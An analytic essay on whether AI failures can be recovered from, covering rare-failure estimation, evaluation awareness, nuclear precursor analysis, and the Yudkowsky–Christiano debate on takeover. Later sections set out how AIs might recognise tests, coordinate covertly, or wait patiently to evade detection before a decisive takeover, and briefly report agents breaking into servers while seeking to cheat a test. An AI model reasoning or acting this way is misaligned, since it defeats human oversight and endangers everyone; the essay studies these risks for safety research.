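Some discoveries are safe to publish because nobody depends on what they break. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. A flaw is much easier to recover from when it is found in a proposed standard than in one that every bank already relies on.

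The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the move to new algorithms was already under way. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems cryptographers rely on, which would leave nothing to switch to.

Other dangerous knowledge can be used against things that can't be replaced. A published method for making people ill, for example, threatens their bodies.

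### Biological misuse and takeover

Whether we can recover from a first failure involving biological weapons depends on what counts as the failure. If a chatbot gives one harmful answer, the developer may still have time to interrupt the weapons project, as described earlier. The first successful release of a pathogen, however, may already kill many people.

A contagious pathogen also keeps spreading after the police have arrested whoever released it. If each infected person infected two others, one case would lead to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. Tests, isolation and vaccines can slow an outbreak, and societies have recovered from terrible ones, but the deaths can't be reversed. The maximum harm from a poison that doesn't spread from person to person is lower, although one attack could still meet OpenAI's threshold for a catastrophe.

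*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of an agent. In the model, expected harm is the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by how widely the harm spreads. Reviewing actions and being able to undo them both reduce reversible harm, but neither can substitute for removing the agent's ability to cause irreversible harm.

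People could not recover from a successful AI takeover. An AI with a *decisive strategic advantage* could disempower humanity if it tried, and people would then be unable to retrain it or switch it off. If the attempt failed, they would still be able to investigate it and respond.

Christiano described two possible routes in the 2021 interview. In one, an AI that manages warehouse logistics pursues good performance figures because its training rewards them, and it falsifies them once. People notice, correct the figures and use the episode as training data. The AI may learn not to falsify figures, or it may learn not to let people correct them next time, which also fits the data. If the corrections that make a low-stakes setting safe taught many AIs in many data centres the second lesson, those AIs might eventually act together and corrupt the feedback permanently.

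In the other route, which Christiano considered far more speculative, AIs behave well only so that people will build more systems like them. If such AIs made most of the world's decisions, a few could start seizing influence and others could follow in a cascade. Watching one AI for its first bad act wouldn't help much if the rest were about to do the same.

Even a severe catastrophe isn't necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that humanity then fails to recover. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and 20% of catastrophes are permanent, the chance of permanent loss is 2%. Better safeguards might prevent most of the recoverable catastrophes and a few of the permanent ones, leaving a 4% chance of catastrophe, of which 40% are permanent. The chance of permanent loss would then fall to 1.6%, even though a catastrophe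 that does happen would be twice as likely to be permanent.

### Small losses that add up

A harm can pass all five tests at every step and still end badly. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still cause enormous trouble there if people didn't understand what it was doing, because each small change could make things worse.

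Suppose that each week a hospital hands an AI 1% of the scheduling decisions its staff still make. Any one week's change would be easy to reverse at the time. But after five years the staff make only 7% of the decisions they used to, and many of the people who knew how to make the rest have left, so the hospital may no longer be able to reverse all 260 changes.

Retraining prevents a harmful pattern only if the training signal includes a penalty for the harm. If the signal rewards savings and every step saves money, retraining will make the AI better at taking the next step. A monitor that adds up evidence, such as CUSUM, has the same weakness, because a step that looks beneficial adds nothing to the sum. More instances give people more chances to notice a problem, but they may also use up the skills or money needed to fix it.

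Buhl and colleagues recognise this gap in their own safety case. For instance, their check for untrue claims in a research paper could miss a paper that is accurate but subtly misleading. Errors that are harmless one by one could then do damage together. Resetting the data centre between runs makes it harder for the agent to coordinate such errors, but the researchers have already read the earlier papers and may have planned their next project around them.

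A limit on the total, like the one on contactless payments, can help where people can measure the harm. For example, the hospital could require staff to make at least half of the scheduling decisions. Such a limit is much harder to set for misleading research, because nobody has a unit for measuring it.

### Losses that are fatal to one person or firm

The low-stakes setting covers decisions that matter little, but people can disagree about whose losses count. If a patient dies after following a model's bad advice, correcting the model doesn't help that patient. A company that loses its only customer database may close, with little effect on the economy. Society can recover from both losses because other people can still find and repair the fault, but the patient and the company cannot.

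Insurance can make some failures recoverable by spreading a loss that would ruin one firm. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same agent, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of a failure that costs $1 million. An annual premium of $1,000 per firm raises $10 million, which covers the ten failures expected each year. This works if the failures are independent. But if a shared fault hits every firm at once in one year out of 1,000, the average annual loss is the same. The bill in that year is $10 billion, and the insurer would probably fail along with its customers.

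## How can the chance of a first failure be estimated before it happens?

A developer that can't tolerate even one failure has to estimate the chance of one from trials in which nothing went wrong. The simplest method assumes that the trials are independent, that someone would notice a failure, and that the trials resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is therefore:

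(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If each trial lasted 12 hours, like a run of the research agent in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 150 days.

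The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, and clean trials alone don't show which. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer that sees one needs 4.7 million trials to support the same claim. If reviewers recognise only half of all failures, the bound after a clean record doubles to 6/*n*.

### What scale does

At a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces one failure a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is:

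1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Over a week it is 99.9%. The table shows how much daily harm a clean test leaves possible.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate, with a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 a day |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 60 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 every 20 days |

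If a single failure would be a catastrophe, even the figure in the last row is far too high. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in use is below 5%, a developer needs about 58 clean trials for every future use. For a year of use at a million queries a day, that means 21 billion trials, which would take 58 years at the same pace. Counting failures is impractical at that scale, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each trial.

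### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A language model can answer the same query differently each time. Safety tests usually record only one answer per query, so a query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries will probably look as safe as one that never does.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the *elicitation probability* instead, which is the probability that a given query produces the harmful behaviour. Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest values. The researchers found that these values rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, which makes it possible to forecast them:

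1. Measure the elicitation probability of each query in a small test set.
2. Take the ten highest values.
3. Fit a line that relates the size of each value to how rare it is. (The line is straight after taking the logarithm of the probability's logarithm.)
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

In the simplified example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries. The exponent of the probability halves from 8 to 4 between those rows, and the forecast assumes that it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries.

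| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 | Forecast |

All 1,000 test queries would probably have passed an ordinary test, but the method predicts that 100,000 queries are likely to include one that produces harm a tenth of the time.

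To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which stood in for real use. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them.

When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test queries, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method. Underestimates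 are the worse mistake because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when each query is asked once. This chance could be high even when no single query was very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these experiments defined harm as one fixed sentence. A model assigns a probability to every text it might produce, so the researchers could calculate the chance of that sentence without waiting for it to appear. But a harmful answer can take many other forms. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for a keyword that indicated harm. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed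 more than half the time.

The method also worked on queries not designed to cause harm. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest chance of picking the harmful option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instruction in the test set had made the harmful option more likely than not, and developers most need a forecast in those cases. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what an agent does.

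### Making rare answers common

Measuring the probability that a prompt elicits harmful output takes many samples when harm is rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first sampled directly, giving 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models 10,000 times each.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when asked once | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
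|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single-answer column used each model's most likely wording, while the other allowed random variation. Two models tied at 1.6% in the single-answer column but differed by ten percentage points in the other, so a quick test can also mislead a developer about which model is safer.

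Their cheaper method is a form of *importance sampling*, an old technique for estimating rare events. The researchers steer a copy of the model, by adjusting its internal activity, so that it produces harmful answers more often. They sample from this unsafe copy and then correct for the change by giving each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the answer from the unsafe copy

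The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of samples.

Suppose the unsafe copy gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 100 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The estimate for the original is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

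The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and making things up, and its advantage was larger for rarer faults. Cutting 21 billion trials twentyfold would still leave about a billion, although forecasting from the highest values could reduce that number much further.

Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording had a large effect. They had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one exact query is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

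Estimates for many queries were better. Using 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests, the researchers accurately predicted how likely the rest were to include a query above a given level of danger. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both parts, which makes this an easier test than predicting entirely new requests.

The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge to recognise harm. The unsafe copy also has to produce the kinds of harm that the original would. If steering makes a model give dangerous instructions more often but doesn't make it more likely to delete files, the samples will be of little use for estimating the chance of file deletion. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying, so nobody yet knows how well the method works for agents that take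 hundreds of steps.

### Near misses

Some industries estimate the chance of a first disaster from events that could have become one. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, so the reactor lost cooling water. A rising water level in one part of the system misled operators, who interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and closing a second valve about 20 minutes later stopped the leak, so the event did no serious harm.

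On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators believed the valve had closed. They cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and the core was badly damaged.

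More than a year before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that the Davis-Besse event might well have damaged the fuel if the reactor had been at full power. In January 1978, an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. Neither organisation warned the companies that ran the plants.

In 1978, the year before the accident, an expert committee recommended analysing such near misses, or *precursors*. The NRC set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, and its first major report came out in 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

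The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged, given the faults that occurred. If equipment was broken but nothing had yet gone wrong with the reactor, they calculate how much the fault raised that chance while it lasted. An event is classed as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

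| Event | Estimated chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Cable fire at Browns Ferry, 1975 | 40% |
| Instrument failure at Rancho Seco, 1978 | 30% |
| Damaged reactor lid and other faults at Davis-Besse, 2002 | 0.6% |
| Stuck valve at Davis-Besse, 1977 | 0.1% |

The event most similar to Three Mile Island only just qualifies as significant. A near miss with a low score can therefore still be important, because the same fault can recur under worse conditions.

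Adding up the scores gives an estimate even when there have been no accidents. Suppose a group of plants runs for 1,000 reactor-years without an accident. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. If analysts find 20 near misses that each had a 1% chance of becoming an accident and one that had a 30% chance, the expected number of accidents is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, or one per 2,000 reactor-years. This estimate is more informative than the bound, but its accuracy depends on the model of the plant and the reporting of faults.

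The programme is still running, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes how 165 reports from plants led to 24 detailed reviews and nine precursors. A tenth precursor had no such report. Of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so, as with dangerous queries, an estimate that misses the worst few cases will be much too low.

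AI developers have near misses to study too. When OpenAI's agents took over an internal server in June 2026, they did little lasting damage, and two weeks later agents from the same tests broke into Hugging Face. Scoring the first event would have been difficult, though, because nobody has a list of what an agent might do next. For a reactor, engineers can list the pumps and valves and estimate how often each one fails. Nuclear plants must also report many faults that harmed nobody, while California's AI law, as described earlier, leaves out some break-ins that harmed nobody.

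### When trials don't resemble real use

Every calculation from clean trials assumes that real use will be like the trials. Suppose one in 1,000 real queries is of a kind the developer never tested, and 1% of those lead to a failure. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, ten times the upper bound that three million clean trials seemed to establish. Running more of the same trials would lower the bound without making the system safer.

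Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only on larger numbers of the same kind of query. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or from a small trial release. This helps if future queries resemble the sampled ones, but attackers adapt to a model's defences, and people find new uses for more capable models.

The conditions of a trial can matter more than the number of trials. For example, Anthropic's millions of mostly harmless records would have been useless for predicting how often Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in hacking tests with live internet access.

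### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a reactor valve, might behave better because an inspector is watching. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use by asking each to classify 413 records of tests and 333 records of real conversations and coding work.

The main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and for each of three companies, the newest model scored highest.

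| Company | Scores, from oldest model to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

In one of the experiments, six models also mistook real coding sessions for tests about half the time. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would therefore behave well in much of its real work too, though still less often than in the tests.

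These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which it may not do unprompted. The question may also prompt suspicion, and the answer could be dishonest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids both problems by examining models' internal activity instead of asking them. In all six models it studied, a simple statistical classifier could use that activity to distinguish test prompts from real use. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they use it.

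Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested also changed its safety-related behaviour. A model may behave well because it expects someone to be checking, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The second case makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is usually a less harmful mistake than making it look safer.

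The rule of three shows how much the first error could matter. If a model recognises a share *s* of the tests and never fails in those, only the remaining tests provide evidence about real use:

upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − s))

With three million clean trials and *s* at 90%, the bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials gives a useful bound. Nobody knows the right value of *s* for current models, because it depends both on how often they recognise a test and on how they behave once they do.

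Measurements from real use would avoid much of this difficulty. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries and forecasting how much longer a model can run at low risk. This could raise an alarm before the first harmful answer, because it would measure how close the model has come to giving one. They haven't tested the idea in live use, and a developer would have to define the harmful behaviour in advance.

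## Can smaller failures teach enough to avoid one that allows no second try?

Trials and near misses help people avoid a disaster only if the lessons still apply when the stakes are higher. Researchers who worry about an AI takeover mostly agree that nobody could use the lessons of a successful one, but they disagree about how far the lessons of smaller AI failures will apply to preventing it.

People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and wars largely by trial and error. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this can't work for a risk that would end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects, because no opportunity would remain to learn from the error. People would have to foresee such threats and pay to prevent them.

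Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar point about AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that people have to get *alignment* (giving an AI the goals its developers intend) right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Joe Carlsmith, who quotes the passage in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), notes that Yudkowsky allows for learning from weaker AIs beforehand.

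### Projects that allow one try

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) The argument has four steps:

1. A project can allow only one try even if its parts allow many.
2. A mechanism for repairing mistakes can itself fail.
3. Lessons from tests that people can survive may not hold in the real case.
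4. An AI can behave well until it has a chance to take over.

A shoe company can redesign a bad shoe many times, but once its founders have spent all their money, they can't start over. Similarly, developers may correct thousands of small AI errors and still have no way to correct a takeover.

The Viking 1 lander illustrates the second step. Its engineers couldn't reach Mars to fix it, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact. Developers can similarly correct an AI by retraining it or shutting it down, but only while those methods still work.

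NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on the ground reproduced an 11-month leak in weightlessness.

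France built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, on the lessons of the First World War. Its commanders expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, which would give them time to move troops. In 1940 the Germans got through before the French could respond adequately, and France fell. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that the forts were meant to force one decisive battle in Belgium, and did. But France lost that battle and had no chance to fight it again, so the example still applies.

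These cases show that careful people can fail at something they get to try only once. Yudkowsky chose them because they were failures, so they can't show how often this happens. Another reply points out that the German attack succeeded, though it was also a single try.

The fourth step has no equivalent in rocketry. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because a dishonest person can repay the ten and wait for the larger loan, as bust-out fraudsters do with a credit line.

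Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should try to build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. He argues that good engineers succeed at difficult projects partly by turning down the ones they don't understand well enough. The conclusion also depends on the premise that people understand AI much less well than NASA understood spaceflight. Yudkowsky asserts this with some force, but the examples of space probes and forts can't show that it's true.

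### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano had already replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there will be a critical try, but complains that Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Researchers can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and study how an AI might fake good behaviour before any AI is dangerous enough for that to be fatal.

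Christiano thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so their ordinary failures won't force them to solve it. In his view, this makes alignment vastly harder as an institutional problem but only somewhat harder as a scientific one.

The same disagreement came up over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The reviewer Clara Collier argued that if AI progress is continuous, people will have more than one chance. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) answers that slow progress gives people practice on related, probably easier problems, but not with an AI that can take over. On this view, work on today's AIs is relevant but not sufficient. In a comment on that essay, Collier said she objected mainly to the book's certainty. She would agree that the risk of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but not that every current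 plan must fail.

"Only one try" describes the consequences of failure but not its probability. Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might be poisoned, but the chance is so small that nobody worries. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, after practising in similar situations with lower stakes. Carlsmith thinks the real concern is that AI may not allow this kind of practice.

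Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, and another commenter on the essay *Irretrievability* call the disagreement quantitative. Marks expects some chance of an irreversible catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and thinks work with weaker AIs can substantially reduce it. How much depends on the time available, how well people use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. Marks says the essay doesn't change this estimate because it shows that the last step may be different, but not by how much.

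How reliably safeguards must carry over from weaker AIs also depends on how they work together. Suppose a developer has six safeguards that all worked on weaker AIs, and each has the same independent chance of working on the first AI that could take over.

| Chance that each safeguard still works | Chance of safety if all six must work | Chance of safety if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 98% |
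| 80% | 26% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 53% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 94% | Nearly 100% |

Two people who agree that 80% of what we learn will carry over could therefore disagree completely about the danger. One commenter says Yudkowsky thinks a single relevant difference is probably enough to be fatal, which is close to the middle column. People who hope to stack many monitors are assuming the last column holds. That column is too optimistic if the safeguards share a weakness, for instance if an AI that can fool one monitor can fool all of them.

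### Many small steps

Several of Yudkowsky's critics hope to replace one big leap with a series of small ones. A comment under *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself) describes a ladder in which people align a fairly weak AI, then use its help to align a slightly stronger one, and so on. Christiano similarly expects developers to keep training AIs as their intelligence gradually increases, so that no safeguard has to survive a drastic jump.

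Taking many small steps instead of one large one reduces the total risk only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps grows. If the large step had a 30% chance of disaster, dividing it into 20 smaller ones would be safer only if each had less than about a 1.8% chance. At 1% per step the total risk would be 18%, and at 3% it would be 46%.

The earlier steps also have to make the later ones safer somehow. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of someone who fears that a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one twice that size, doesn't reduce the danger of the full-sized bomb if the atmosphere ignites only above some threshold. The small tests would be more useful if they produced measurable warning signs. With AI, this means weaker systems would have to show mild versions of the problems that matter later.

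Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argues in another reply that "first" and "critical" are both matters of degree. The eleventh launch of an identical space capsule is hardly a first try, even with new astronauts aboard. Kokotajlo expects several tries with AI that are both first and critical, because each generation of AI will help build the next. With two such tries, each with an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 56%.

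He proposes massive, realistic tests to make the dangerous try less of a first, and redundant safeguards, monitoring and some reward for AIs that cooperate to make it less critical. But he doubts that companies racing one another would pause long enough to do this properly, and he puts the chance of failure under their present plans at around 80% or 90%. His overall estimate is lower because governments might agree on rules that slow the race.

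### Carlsmith's four kinds of advantage

Whether people can respond to a first attempt depends partly on how many AIs the attempt needs to succeed. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, and the last column of the table adds what each implies for detection.

| Type | What it means | What people could gain by noticing the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could disempower humanity without help from other AIs | Almost nothing, because the attempt would succeed |
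| Coordination | A group of AIs could do it together, and they are able to coordinate | Little once the group acts, though its messages might reveal the plan earlier |
| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose control if enough AIs seized power within a short period, even without a shared plan | A last chance to stop the others, if people respond fast enough |
| Long-term correlation | Humanity would lose control if enough AIs seized power over a long period, even without a shared plan | Usually enough time to deal with one AI before the next one acts |

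Carlsmith counts copies of a model as a single agent if they share a history and work toward the same outcome in the world. Ten thousand such copies could therefore have a unilateral advantage, even though their actions would look to an observer like the work of a large group.

The best defence against an AI gaining a unilateral advantage is to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist. But that may require other AIs, and relying on them can create a coordination advantage. If only a superintelligent AI can defend a network against a superintelligent hacker, for example, people have to trust the defender, and the hacker and defender may be able to do together what neither could do alone.

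Carlsmith thinks this will be hard to avoid, though not impossible. Ordinary software and people could do some of the defending. Developers could also deny AIs the private channels they would need to make a plan. This would probably work better against slightly superhuman AIs than against much more capable ones. OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages during the Hugging Face incident, which shows that such channels can appear without anyone planning them and can leave a lot of evidence.

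Cutting off communication between AIs doesn't prevent correlated attempts. A war or natural disaster could give many AIs a reason to act at the same time. So could another AI's attempt, if the others expected to share in its success or feared that its capture would lead people to restrict them too. In that case, the first attempt would prompt the other AIs to act just as it alerted people to the danger.

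When attempts happen independently, whether people face them one at a time or several at once depends on how long the response takes compared with the time between attempts. Suppose it takes 30 days to contain an AI that has escaped. If a new one escapes every six months, people can finish dealing with each before the next. If one escapes every three days, about ten will be loose at any time, and people may need longer than 30 days to contain each.

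People may not know when any of these points has arrived. Carlsmith notes that an attempt to take over succeeds with some probability, so successive AIs may have, say, a 1% chance, then 5%, then 30%, with no clear line between those that can't do it and those that can. Whether people see an attempt at 1% depends on whether an AI would try at those odds.

### Why an AI might wait

A borrower who plans to disappear with the money gains only $10 by stealing a first loan of $10. Repaying it keeps open the chance of a billion-dollar loan, and even a one-in-a-million chance of stealing that much is worth $1,000 on average. An AI that expected people to catch it after its first harmful act would face a similar choice. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine thousands of AIs "all waiting against a calculated day".

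Good detection can strengthen this incentive. Suppose an AI can steal 1 unit at a time, and people have a 5% chance of catching it after each theft. It can expect to take 20 units before they stop it. It could instead wait for a single decisive act that has a 10% chance of gaining 100 units, which is worth 10 on average. If it has to choose, the small thefts are better. But if detection improves until people always catch the first theft, the small thefts are worth only 1 unit, and the decisive act becomes the better choice.

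Detection is still useful because it prevents many small thefts. But a monitor that always catches the second instance can't deter an agent that needs only one. To make the decisive act unattractive too, people would have to reduce its chance of success to below 1%, for example by limiting what the AI can access.

A clean record is also less informative if a dangerous AI can wait before acting. Suppose people give a new AI a 70% chance of being harmless, a 20% chance of being dangerous but careless, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and patient. A careless AI would get through a year of monitoring without a violation 5% of the time, while a harmless or patient one always would. After a clean year, the chance that the AI is careless falls to about 1%, but the chance that it is patient rises to about 12%. More clean years would hardly change the 12%, because a harmless AI and a patient one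 behave alike until the patient one acts.

### What an AI would need in order to wait

An AI would first need to foresee that people would catch a small violation, that being caught would deprive it of a better opportunity later, and that this opportunity was likely to come. It would also have to recognize the opportunity when it arrived. Models can already often tell a test from real use, but if such an AI mistook a test for a real opportunity, it would reveal itself, and if it made the opposite mistake, it might never act.

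To wait strategically, an AI must also have goals that extend into the distant future. An AI whose only goal is a high score on its current task gains nothing from a takeover two years later. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for ways to cheat on a test, which looks more like pursuing an immediate goal than following a long plan. That is some evidence against strategic waiting in those models, but it is weak evidence about others, because a model that was waiting wouldn't have produced an incident to study.

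An AI that waits for a better chance to take over might be replaced before it gets one. Suppose an AI could try now with a 1% chance of success or wait two years for a 50% chance, and each month there is a 10% chance that developers replace it. It has an 8% chance of surviving two years, so waiting gives it a 4% chance of success overall, which is better than acting now. If the monthly chance of replacement is 20%, waiting gives it only about a 0.2% chance, and acting now is better. Rapid replacement could therefore make dangerous AIs reveal themselves while they are still weak.

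This protection disappears if the replacement has the same goals, because the old AI can then leave the takeover to its successor. The assumption that goals would persist from one AI to the next is one of the less certain parts of the argument. An AI might also care what happens to itself in particular, in which case a successor with similar goals would not satisfy it.

The AI would also need self-control across every copy and every conversation. Even a tiny chance of revealing its intentions in one conversation would add up over millions of them. Developers might miss every slip, or take the slips for ordinary errors, but a plan that depends on perfect discipline is harder to carry out at that scale. If there were a rival AI, waiting would also risk letting it act first.

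Christiano gives a reason to doubt that AIs will hide their abilities. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and that training selects against any AI that holds back. So before an AI can do something extremely dangerous, people should see other AIs do something slightly less impressive.

This argument is stronger for abilities than for intentions. An AI that did excellent work while waiting for a chance to take over would score well in training. Christiano accepts that, at some level of capability, AIs with a wide range of motives would behave well in training because this preserves their influence. People might therefore learn from training that an AI could take over, but not whether it would try.

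### Whether the AI gets a second try

The "one try" argument can also apply to the AI. Several commenters on *Irretrievability* ask why its first takeover attempt should succeed if human first attempts so often fail. The AI would have no experience of a real takeover either, and it would have to predict how billions of people would react.

If an AI tries to take control and fails, it can try something else as long as nobody notices the attempt or nobody can find the AI afterwards, but humanity can't try again if it loses. A failed attempt might also do permanent damage, for instance by releasing a pathogen. Stopping one AI also doesn't prevent developers from building another.

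One commenter worries that failed attempts could teach later AIs more than they teach people. Early attempts might be so clumsy that companies cover them up, or treat them as security problems and fix only the flaw the AI used. Later AIs could then learn from what went wrong, and the public could conclude that rogue AIs aren't very dangerous. A first failed takeover attempt would be most useful to defenders if they published what happened, looked for the same motive in other models, and checked whether their fix still worked on the next generation.

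### Evidence that could settle it

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on more than the tone of their argument suggests. Both think that powerful AIs could permanently disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that there may be no obvious warning that everyone accepts. Neither thinks people could undo a successful takeover by retraining the AIs, as they could correct a failure in a low-stakes setting. Both also think people can learn something from experiments on weaker AIs. They disagree about how much AI will change before it becomes dangerous, and about how much useful safety research AIs will do before then.

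Yudkowsky (2016), in an exchange with Christiano, was already nervous about whether their disagreement would be "testable before the mission-critical stage". For example, simple learning systems might show alarming faults that more capable ones would outgrow, but the world might end before anyone could confirm that the faults had disappeared.

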